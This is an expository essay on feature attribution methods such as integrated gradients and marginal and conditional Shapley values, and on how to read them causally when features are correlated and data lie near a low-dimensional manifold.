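# Reading Feature Attributions Causally When Inputs Are Correlated and Data Lie Near a Low-Dimensional Manifold

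## Feature attributions and three causal questions

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that divides the credit for a single prediction among those inputs. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, existing debt might get most of the credit and a short employment history a little. Engineers use these scores to look for faults in a model, applicants to learn why they were rejected, and scientists to decide which gene to test next. They all tend to read a high score as a cause, concluding that the debt raised the risk and that less debt would lower it. That reading can fail because the inputs of a real model are correlated and real data fill only a thin part of the space of inputs the model accepts. It can also fail because "cause" may mean a cause of the prediction or a cause of the outcome being predicted.

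### A forecast from two numbers

Take an invented model that forecasts the chance of rain, in percent, from a barometer reading b in hectopascals and the cloud cover c in percent:

f(b, c) = 40 − 2 × (b − 1010) + 0.5 × (c − 50)

On an average day, the barometer reads 1010, cloud cover is 50%, and the forecast is 40. Today the barometer reads 1000, cloud cover is 80%, and the forecast is 75. The attribution assigns 20 of the 35 extra points to the low barometer reading and 15 to the clouds. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for linear models, in which feature i gets βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

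Every such score needs a baseline for comparison, which here is the average day. A different baseline gives different scores. If yesterday's barometer reading was also 1000 but clouds covered only half the sky, yesterday's forecast was 60. With yesterday as the baseline, the clouds get all 15 points of the difference and the barometer gets none.

A linear model's sensitivity to a given input is the same everywhere in the input space. A neural network's output may depend on an input in one region but not in another, so an attribution method must specify where to measure sensitivity.

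The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes when input i moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For the rain model, it is (−2, 0.5) every day. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart to linear weights, then give an example where it fails. They use the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

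Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full rise in the output. A program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network. Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which can follow any path from baseline to input, and different paths can give different scores.

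Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. For an attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings. The method needs a value function v, a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in some set S are known. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

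where d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, explain the weight in front of it: if the features arrive in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival.

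A model needs a value for every feature, so v has to replace the unknown ones. If it uses the values of the average day, the rain model gives 40 with nothing known, 60 with only the barometer known, 55 with only the clouds known and 75 with both known. Adding the barometer raises the output by 20 whether it is added first (60 − 40) or second (75 − 55), so its score is 20. By the same arithmetic, the clouds get 15. Average values are only one choice, and researchers dispute which replacement is right when features are correlated. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because d features make 2ᵈ sets. Beyond about 20 features, software generally has to sample the sets or exploit the structure of the model.

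Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for a linear model with a shared baseline, but they can differ when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input, so a slight change in x₂ never changes the output. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. Attribution methods often disagree in practice, too. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

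Two properties come up again and again in arguments over these methods:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. In the rain model, 20 + 15 = 75 − 40.
- Sensitivity: a feature that the model ignores, in the sense that its value never alters the output, gets a score of zero.

Sensitivity, as used here, is what Sundararajan and colleagues call "Sensitivity(b)" and game theorists call the dummy or null player property. It differs from "Sensitivity(a)", which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if it alone differs from the baseline and the prediction also differs. The gradient satisfies sensitivity but not completeness, while integrated gradients satisfy both. Shapley values always satisfy completeness, with v(∅) serving as the baseline's prediction, but whether they satisfy sensitivity depends on how v replaces missing features.

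### Observing a value and setting it

Completeness and sensitivity concern only the model. Causal claims require a description of how the variables affect one another, usually a causal graph. Such a graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also affects the weather, so the needle's position and rain are correlated although neither causes the other. A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both make a lawn wet. A collider creates an association between its causes only among cases that share its value. Rain and sprinkler use may be unrelated over the whole year, but if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained.

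Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y in the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. This intervention deletes every arrow into X in the causal graph and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

Some made-up numbers show how much the chance of rain can differ between seeing the needle at "low" and pushing it there. Suppose the pressure is low on half of all days, rain follows 70 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the others, and the barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times out of ten. When the needle points to "low", the pressure really is low 90 percent of the time, so the chance of rain is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 percent. If someone instead pushes the needle to "low" every morning, the pressure is still low on half of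 all days, and the chance of rain is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent, the same as before anyone touched the dial. Only the weights differ between the two sums, because the needle's position is no longer evidence about the pressure once someone sets it by hand.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds a small learning problem on the same graph, with a dog that can touch the barometer. The touch makes the reading high whatever the pressure, so the pressure can no longer be inferred from the reading. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives a medical example. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing off the stain would not be expected to change the risk.

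### Where the data lie

The barometer reading and the cloud cover are correlated. If cloud cover is about 3 points higher for each hectopascal the reading is lower, then days plotted with the reading on one axis and the cloud cover on the other lie near a sloping line through (1010, 50) and (1000, 80). Most of the plane is empty. For instance, a reading of 1000 under a nearly clear sky does not occur.

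The support of the data is the set of input combinations that can occur, here a narrow band around the line. The data manifold is the low-dimensional shape that the data lie near, which is the line itself here and a curved surface when there are more features. The two are not quite interchangeable, because if the scatter around the line has long, thin tails, the support may be the whole plane even though nearly every day falls close to the line.

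The model gives an output everywhere in the plane, and attribution methods use its outputs even where there are no data. The Shapley calculation above used the outputs of 60 at (1000, 50) and 55 at (1010, 80), and both points lie well off the line. Sarpong and Commey give a more extreme example, in which two features are always equal. Replacing one at a time then produces inputs such as (1, 0), which the data can never contain. The straight path of integrated gradients stays on the line of days here because that line is straight and contains both endpoints, but on a curved manifold the path would pass through regions without data.

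A direction is tangent to the manifold at a point if a small enough step along it ends at a distance from the manifold that is negligible compared with the length of the step. A normal direction is perpendicular to all the tangent ones. In the plane of days, "1 hectopascal down and 3 points of cloud up" is tangent, and "3 hectopascals up and 1 point of cloud up" is normal. Any change of the inputs is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. For example, lowering the barometer number by 1 without changing the clouds is a step of length 1, with a part of length 0.32 along the line and a part of length 0.95 perpendicular to it.

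Those lengths rest on an arbitrary choice to count one hectopascal as equal to one point of cloud cover. The scales of the axes determine which directions are perpendicular, and rescaling both features to the same spread makes the two parts equal, at about 0.71 each. On either scale, changing only one feature moves the input partly away from the data.

### What the barometer does to the forecast and to the rain

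The causal chains in the rain example end in both the forecast and the rain itself. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, put both into one causal graph by adding the prediction to the graph of the real variables, with an arrow into it from every input of the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also distinguish the real feature of an object from the number that the program receives. The two are usually equal, but one can imagine changing the number while the real feature stays the same. With these two distinctions, "what does the barometer do?" becomes three questions.

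**What does an input do to the prediction?** If you enter 1000 where the barometer showed 1010 and leave the cloud number alone, the forecast rises by 20 points. Janzing and colleagues point out that answering this question requires knowing only that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true by construction, however the real features affect one another. A developer debugging a model might ask this question when they suspect that the forecast relies too heavily on one cheap sensor.

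**What does a real feature do to the prediction?** Here the change happens in the world and also changes everything the feature influences. If someone pushes the needle down by 10 hectopascals, the forecast again rises by 20 points, since the needle affects only the reading. But if the air pressure itself falls by 10 hectopascals, and falling pressure causes clouds, cloud cover rises by 30 points and the forecast by 35. Blöbaum and Shimizu give a more worrying example, a classifier that labels patients healthy or sick from the dose of a medicine, their blood pressure and their heart rate. A higher dose may also raise heart rate and blood pressure, which the classifier uses too, so more medicine may not lead to the label "healthy" even if the weight on the dose suggests it would.

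An applicant who wants a different decision asks this second question, because applicants can change their circumstances but cannot directly edit the bank's spreadsheet. It is easy to answer the developer's question instead. In one of their cases, on refused borrowers, Chen and colleagues let simulated applicants reset one feature after another to its average while the remaining features stayed fixed. This calculation is right for a real applicant only if the features do not influence one another. Someone who takes a second job to raise their income may also pay off a loan, or may give up the first job after a few months.

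**What does a real feature do to the real outcome?** Pushing the needle raises the forecast by 20 points but doesn't change the chance of rain. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Symptoms are one of the model's inputs, so a visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted while still being just as infectious. König and colleagues call a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the underlying state "improvement", and they argue that advice to applicants should aim at improvement. So a loan applicant may care about the second question, while the bank, which wants its money back, cares about the third.

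The third question belongs above all to scientists. A cancer biologist who trains a model to predict drug response from gene expression, to take another case from Chen and colleagues, has little interest in that particular model and wants to know which genes determine the response. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write what such a person is after as a difference between two settings of a feature:

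Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

This is the average outcome with feature i set one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome with it set one below. They compared this effect with a Shapley-based importance score on data from five small causal graphs, and found that features with no effect could score high and features with a large effect could score low. One high-scoring variable was an effect of the outcome, and another was a collider, caused jointly by the outcome and a second feature. Changing either would not change the outcome. In a chain from X₁ to X₂ to the outcome, X₁ scored low although changing it would have a large effect, because X₁ adds no predictive information when X₂ is already an input to the model. A feature that shared a common cause with the outcome also scored low, which was correct in this case, but only because the common cause was also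 an input. Stranger cases include suppressors, which receive weight because they cancel noise in another feature.

Blöbaum and Shimizu show that the answers to the second and third questions, the effect on the prediction and the effect on the outcome, generally differ unless the model's inputs are exactly the direct causes of the outcome. Few models meet that condition, because their builders choose inputs that predict well, and an outcome's consequences often predict it better than its causes do. If none of the variables in the graph causes the outcome, changing any input can change the prediction but not the outcome.

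The literature often uses the same terms for these different questions. Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods as associational, and say that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues treat the same kind of score as the result of an intervention, without such assumptions. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's numerical input, not on the real-world quantity it represents.

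Even the requirement of sensitivity depends on the question being asked. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) modifies integrated gradients so that a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features, according to a user-supplied causal graph. Suppose a model uses only one gene, and a second gene regulates it. The regulator can then get a non-zero score even though the model does not use it. A developer would have to consider that score wrong, since changing the regulator's value cannot alter the output, but a biologist looking for the regulator could use it.

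## Correlated features and the choice of replacement values

Every Shapley value depends on the value used to replace a missing feature. In the rain example, that was the feature's value on the average day. Other replacements can give very different scores when features are correlated.

Suppose every day lies exactly on the sloping line of barometer readings and cloud cover. Someone who knows only that the barometer reads 1000 can then work out that cloud cover is 80%, so their best guess at the forecast is 75, not the 60 that comes from pairing a reading of 1000 with average clouds. Knowing only the cloud cover also leads to 75. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore adds all 35 extra points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 17.5 when the two orders are averaged. With average values as replacements, the barometer got 20 and the clouds 15. The two calculations use the same model,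 day and Shapley formula, and differ only in how they fill in the unknown feature.

### Two value functions

Write S for the set of known features, x_S for their values in the case at hand, and R for the remaining features. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where the values X_R come from the whole population, without regard to x_S. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

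which averages the output only over cases that share the known values.

The marginal and conditional values can both be computed from a spreadsheet of past days. To get the marginal value of "the barometer reads 1000", you set the barometer column to 1000 in every row, leave the cloud data unchanged, run the model on all the rows and average the forecasts. To get the conditional value, you average the model's forecasts over only the rows where the barometer really read 1000, leaving those rows unchanged.

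Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that people often justify Shapley values by a uniqueness theorem, under which no other division of the credit satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't help with choosing it. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that the marginal and conditional versions coincide if the features are independent, since the known features then carry no information about the missing ones.

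The marginal version breaks the link between known and missing features but keeps the links among the missing ones, because it takes all of X_R from the same row. Some software draws each missing feature separately instead, which is a different method. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with f = x₁ × x₂, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output over real rows is 0.5, so the scores sum to 0.5. If you draw the two features separately, the average output is 0.25 and the scores sum to 0.75. Separate draws also produce more input combinations that can't occur. Even so, the analysts who compared several versions for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated separate draws the clearest.

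### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The standard example of the disagreement comes from Janzing and colleagues. Their model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂ entirely. Both features are binary, each is 1 half the time, and they are always equal. At the input (1, 1), the two value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
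| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the third row. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the marginal rule, x₁ still comes from the whole population, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

Averaged over the two orders of arrival, the conditional score of x₂ is ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4. The score of x₁ is also 1/4, so the unused feature, x₂, gets half of the total credit, which is 1/2. The marginal score of x₂ is zero, and x₁ gets all the credit.

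This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees a score of zero for a player who contributes nothing to v. Under the conditional rule, x₂ does contribute to v, because it reveals the value of x₁. Janzing et al. and Sundararajan and Najmi both give this explanation. Users of the scores probably want the property that the previous section called sensitivity, which concerns f. Marginal values have this property, but conditional values don't.

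The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and the model ended up using only three of the ten features. The other seven still received credit under conditional values. Chen and colleagues found something similar with a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on 25,535 people from a US health survey. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to explain, it received conditional credit and the other features' scores shrank. So a feature's conditional score can depend on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation.

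Estimating conditional values is also hard. If only one patient in the data has a blood pressure of exactly 101.33, the average over all patients with that blood pressure is based on one patient. When every value is unique, the first feature added determines the prediction, and averaging over the orders gives all features the same score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to produce this result. The usual remedy is to average over patients with similar values, but then the scores depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

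### How correlation moves credit in a linear model

Equal features are an extreme case. For partial correlation, take the linear model

f(x₁, x₂) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Assume also that the expected value of one feature is a straight-line function of the other, so that E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] = ρx₁ and E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] = ρx₂. This holds if the features are jointly Gaussian. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

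The conditional value function then takes four values:

- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = β₁x₁ + ρβ₂x₁
- v({2}) = β₂x₂ + ρβ₁x₂
- v({1, 2}) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

The first feature adds v({1}) − v(∅) = β₁x₁ + ρβ₂x₁ if it arrives first. If it arrives second, it adds v({1, 2}) − v({2}) = β₁x₁ − ρβ₁x₂. The average of the two is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

and by the same steps

φ₂ = β₂x₂ − (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives this formula. The marginal scores are β₁x₁ and β₂x₂, because a missing feature averages to zero whatever the value of the other. Correlation therefore moves (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂) from x₂'s score to x₁'s and leaves the total unchanged. The term ρβ₂x₁ is the expected contribution of x₂ given x₁, and it is halved because x₁ comes first in only half of the orders.

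Suppose instead that the model does not use the first feature, so β = (0, 1), and take ρ = 0.9 and x = (1, 1). The conditional scores are 0.45 and 0.55, while the marginal scores are 0 and 1. If the correlation were −0.9, the conditional scores at the same input would be −0.45 and 1.45, so the unused feature would seem to lower the prediction.

The transfer vanishes when β₂x₁ = β₁x₂, for example when both features have the same weight and the same value. Two correlated features can then get the same scores under both rules, so a check on a single case may miss the difference between the rules. The difference reappears once the weights differ. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If only the last two features are correlated, at 0.9, the formula changes their scores to 2.45 and 2.55, which are nearly equal even though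 one weight is 50 percent larger than the other.

### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one because it describes an intervention. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Separate each real feature from the number that goes into the program. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each real feature to its number, and an arrow runs from each number to the output. The real features may influence one another or share hidden causes in any way at all.
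2. No arrow runs from one number to another. The numbers are correlated only because the real features behind them are.
3. Set the numbers in S to x_S from outside. By the rule for the do-operator, this deletes the arrows that run into those numbers from their real features, and nothing else.
4. The numbers in R still copy their real features. They keep the joint distribution that they have in the whole population, including the correlations among themselves.
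5. The average output under this intervention is therefore the marginal value function:

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Seeing that x₁ is 1 would be evidence about x₂ as well, as with the barometer's needle, but typing in a 1 is not.

The marginal Shapley value measures an input's causal effect on the prediction, averaged in a particular way. To compute it, you draw a random case from the population and overwrite its inputs one at a time, in random order, with the values from the case you want to explain. The marginal Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when you overwrite input i.

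That differs from the effect of editing input i in the case at hand. In the model f = x₁ × x₂ with equal features, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 at the input (1, 1) lowers the output by 1. The marginal score of x₁ is only 0.25, because the average also includes random cases where x₂ is 0 and x₁ makes no difference. Making the edit and rerunning the model shows directly what one edit does to one prediction.

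The argument also doesn't show how changing a real feature affects the prediction. In the model that uses only x₁, x₁ might record whether a lamp is on and x₂ whether its switch is up. Flipping the real switch then changes the lamp, and with it the model's output, although the switch's marginal score is zero. If x₁ is instead the switch and x₂ the lamp, unscrewing the bulb leaves the output unchanged. The joint distribution and the model are the same in both cases, so the marginal and conditional scores are too. But the effect of changing the real feature recorded by x₂ differs between the cases, so neither kind of score can determine it.

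### The case for conditional values

Janzing and colleagues recount that in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP, a popular method and software package for Shapley attributions, with the conditional value function. Because that function was hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated it with the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal function in the first place. Others accepted the conditional definition and tried to improve the approximation.

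Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the premise that v(S) should be close to the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation minimizes expected squared error, so on this reading it is the natural choice. A rule that ignores the correlations discards information carried by the known features. They estimated the conditional distributions in several ways, for example by assuming Gaussian features or by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the one being explained.

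In their simulations, conditional values seem to work much better than marginal ones. With ten skewed, correlated features, the marginal method's average error was 1.182 and their best method's was 0.199. The choice also mattered on real data, in a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of people's bank accounts. For one customer, one group of correlated features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the conditional scores, but lowered it the most according to the marginal scores.

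But the "true" Shapley values in those simulations were conditional ones, so the marginal method was bound to do worse. Janzing and colleagues did the reverse. They used linear models, took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct score of feature i, and found much larger errors for the conditional method. For a linear model, though, that expression is the marginal Shapley value. Both sets of experiments test how well software computes a quantity that has already been chosen, so they can't show whether to choose marginal or conditional values.

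*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers arguments that depend less directly on the definition. One concerns models that conceal their use of a sensitive feature. If a person's sex can be worked out from the other inputs, a programmer can replace sex in the model's formula with that calculation. The new model makes the same predictions for every real person, but it no longer uses the sex column, so the marginal score of sex is zero.

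Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with census data. After training a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, they trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its overall marginal score for sex was zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. They describe the conditional score as measuring the model's dependence on the information in a feature, whereas the marginal score measures whether the feature appears in the model's formula.

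Sundararajan and Najmi also appeal to fairness, but to argue the opposite. They object that a conditional score may lead an auditor to believe that a bank used a feature it had kept out of its model. I don't think either side is wrong, because an auditor could have either of two complaints in mind. A zero marginal score is good evidence that changing the entry for sex wouldn't change anyone's prediction, but it is no evidence that men and women with typical records for their sex get the same predictions.

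Frye and colleagues also work out what conditional values mean when a classifier is perfect, in the sense that its output equals the true probability p(y | x) of the label y. Averaging that probability over the missing features, given the known ones, leaves

v(S) = p(y | x_S)

which no longer mentions the model. Each feature then gets credit for how much it helps to predict the label. To check this on imperfect models, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about their use of other drugs. They trained one forest of decision trees on all ten features and computed its conditional scores. Then they trained a separate forest on every subset of the features, 1,024 in all, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The two sets of scores agreed.

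In a third experiment, the right answer does not depend on either value function. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In 1 percent of cases, the first five features were instead readings of the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector, which found these cases without error, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features got the five largest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds with the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

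The marginal method went wrong because mixing values from different rows breaks the correlations among the features, and a detector of broken correlations flags the mixtures as outliers. Frye and colleagues object more broadly that a model's behaviour on such impossible inputs is uncontrolled. The experiment is good evidence that marginal scores can mislead someone who asks why a case is unusual. It doesn't refute the causal argument, because the scores still correctly measure how the detector responds, on average, when someone overwrites its inputs.

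Rozenfeld considers what conditional Shapley values would mean if they were read causally. Suppose x₁ causes x₂, and a method credits x₁ with its whole effect, including its influence through x₂, and credits x₂ with the rest. In the linear example with β = (0, 1), ρ = 0.9 and x = (1, 1), the scores are 0.9 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. If x₂ causes x₁ instead, the scores are 0 and 1. Averaging the two cases gives 0.45 and 0.55, which are the conditional Shapley values. So reading the conditional scores causally amounts to assuming that each feature causes the other and averaging the results.

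Rozenfeld's conclusion that the conditional approach is fundamentally unsound and mistakes correlation for causation seems too strong. A conditional expectation correctly describes what knowing a feature's value tells us about the prediction, and Aas and colleagues don't need it to do more than that. The mistake arises only when a reader interprets the score as a causal effect.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

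Chen and colleagues propose to resolve the dispute by basing the choice on the application. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for understanding the process behind the data. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

In the experiment with refused borrowers, up to ten features per applicant were reset to their averages in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds of default, so resetting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its marginal score. The experiment confirms that marginal values measure the effect of changing the model's inputs, not the effect of changing a borrower's circumstances.

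For the other half, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal one at every position in the list. This is probably because Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and give the others no weight. If it picks the wrong one, the true cause gets a marginal score of zero, but conditional values still give it some of the credit.

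You can get the same benefit by changing the model instead. Elastic Net, another way of training a linear model, spreads weight across correlated features. With Elastic Net, marginal values recovered the causal genes about as well as conditional values had with Lasso. Training it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

I find the advice to be "true to the model" more convincing than the advice to be "true to the data", at least for anyone looking for causes. Chen and colleagues built their drug response from 40 genes, so no gene could be a consequence of the response, and no hidden factor could affect both a gene and the response except through those 40. A gene outside the 40 could predict the response only because it was correlated with genes inside. Under those conditions, spreading credit across a correlated group is a sensible way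 to avoid missing a cause, though it also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with the cause. In real patients, some genes may be more active *because* of the disease, and a high conditional score wouldn't make them useful drug targets. Conditional scores reflect associations in the data, so they don't answer the third causal question.

Chen and colleagues note that the choice disappears when the features are independent. They suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. An analyst would first have to find those factors, but could then change one without producing an unrealistic input.

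### Two meanings of "interventional"

Much of the literature, including Chen and colleagues, calls marginal Shapley values "interventional", as does the SHAP software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models made of decision trees, use the marginal value function by default under that name. The word refers to Janzing and colleagues' intervention, which overwrites the numbers that go into the program.

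Other authors use the word for an intervention on the real features. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal Shapley values by

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls the corresponding quantity an "interventional expectation", while noting that parts of the literature use "interventional SHAP" for the marginal version. Chen and colleagues write nearly the same formula for marginal values. The symbols can't settle which is meant, because do(X_S = x_S) has no definite meaning until someone says which causal graph it acts on. In Janzing and colleagues' graph, the numbers don't influence one another. In a graph of the real features, one variable may influence another, as air pressure does the clouds.

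A further variant, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the real features but replaces the model's output by the real outcome, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains. The names line up with the three causal questions like this:

| Scores | What someone sets | What v(S) averages | Causal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | the numbers fed to the model | the prediction | effect of an input on the prediction |
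| Causal Shapley values | the real features | the prediction | effect of a real feature on the prediction |
| do-Shapley values | the real features | the real outcome | effect of a real feature on the outcome |
| Conditional Shapley values | nothing | the prediction | none of the three |

Marginal and causal Shapley values agree if no real feature influences another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* states a stricter condition, a causal graph with no dependencies among the features, but the values also agree when features are correlated only through a common cause. If a hidden factor drives both x₁ and x₂, setting the real x₁ does not change the distribution of the real x₂. An analyst who can defend the assumption that no real feature influences another may read marginal scores as averaged effects of real features on the prediction. However, the analyst cannot establish this assumption from the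 model or the correlations, and it is plainly false for features like income and debt.

Scores labelled "interventional" in a paper or a software menu are almost certainly marginal if nobody had to supply a causal graph of the real features. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most commonly used packages compute marginal scores. Older results from tree models need more care, because an earlier version of TreeSHAP filled in missing features based on how the trees had split the training data. Aas and colleagues found that version hardly better than the marginal method at estimating conditional values. Frye and colleagues found that it roughly followed the marginal scores but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first.

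## What training leaves undetermined away from the data

Marginal Shapley values depend on a model's outputs at input combinations that never occur. In the rain example, those outputs came from an invented formula. In a trained model, they come from a formula whose weights were adjusted until the predictions matched known outcomes, all from cases that really occurred. Two trained models can therefore give the same forecast on every possible day but different forecasts for a reading of 1000 under a clear sky. As a result, their attributions for an ordinary day can differ too.

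### Income and tax

Suppose everyone pays exactly 40% of their income in tax. A linear model has two inputs, income m and tax t, and has to predict a target that equals income for everyone in the data:

f(m, t) = w₁m + w₂t

Because t = 0.4m for every person, the prediction is (w₁ + 0.4w₂)m. It is right for everyone as long as

w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 1

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 2.5) both satisfy this equation, as does every other point on the line through them, such as (3, −5). Testing on real people can't distinguish these models, however many people take part.

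Now take someone who earns 60 (in thousands) where the average is 50, and who therefore pays 24 in tax where the average is 20. Every model on the line predicts 60, which is 10 above the average prediction. The marginal scores, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), divide those 10 points in very different ways:

| Weights (income, tax) | Score of income | Score of tax |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 10 |
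| (0.862, 0.345) | 8.62 | 1.38 |
| (3, −5) | 30 | −20 |

Integrated gradients with the average person as the baseline give the same scores, even though the straight path from the average person to this one stays within the data. A realistic path is not enough to determine the scores because the data fix only the total of 10. Dividing that total among the inputs requires a separate derivative for each one, and the data contain no examples of income changing while tax stays the same.

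A training program still has to return one set of weights, and it usually chooses them by adding a regulariser, a penalty on large weights, to the prediction error. A very light penalty on the sum of squared weights selects the point on the line with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (1, 0.4)/1.16, or (0.862, 0.345). Income then gets 0.862 of the credit and tax gets 0.4 × 0.345 = 0.138. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, as in Lasso, selects (1, 0) and credits income alone, because tax would need a weight of 2.5 to produce the same predictions.

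These results also depend on the units. If you measure tax in units that make it numerically equal to income, the squared penalty splits the credit evenly, while the absolute penalty has no single solution because every split with non-negative weights has the same penalty. If you record income in dollars and tax in cents, the tax figure is 40 times the income figure. The squared penalty then gives tax 99.9% of the credit, and the absolute penalty gives it all of the credit.

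The people, the tax system and the predictions are the same throughout, so the scores depend only on the regulariser and the units. Analysts often rescale all features to the same spread before training, which here would produce the even split. This convention is reasonable, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other.

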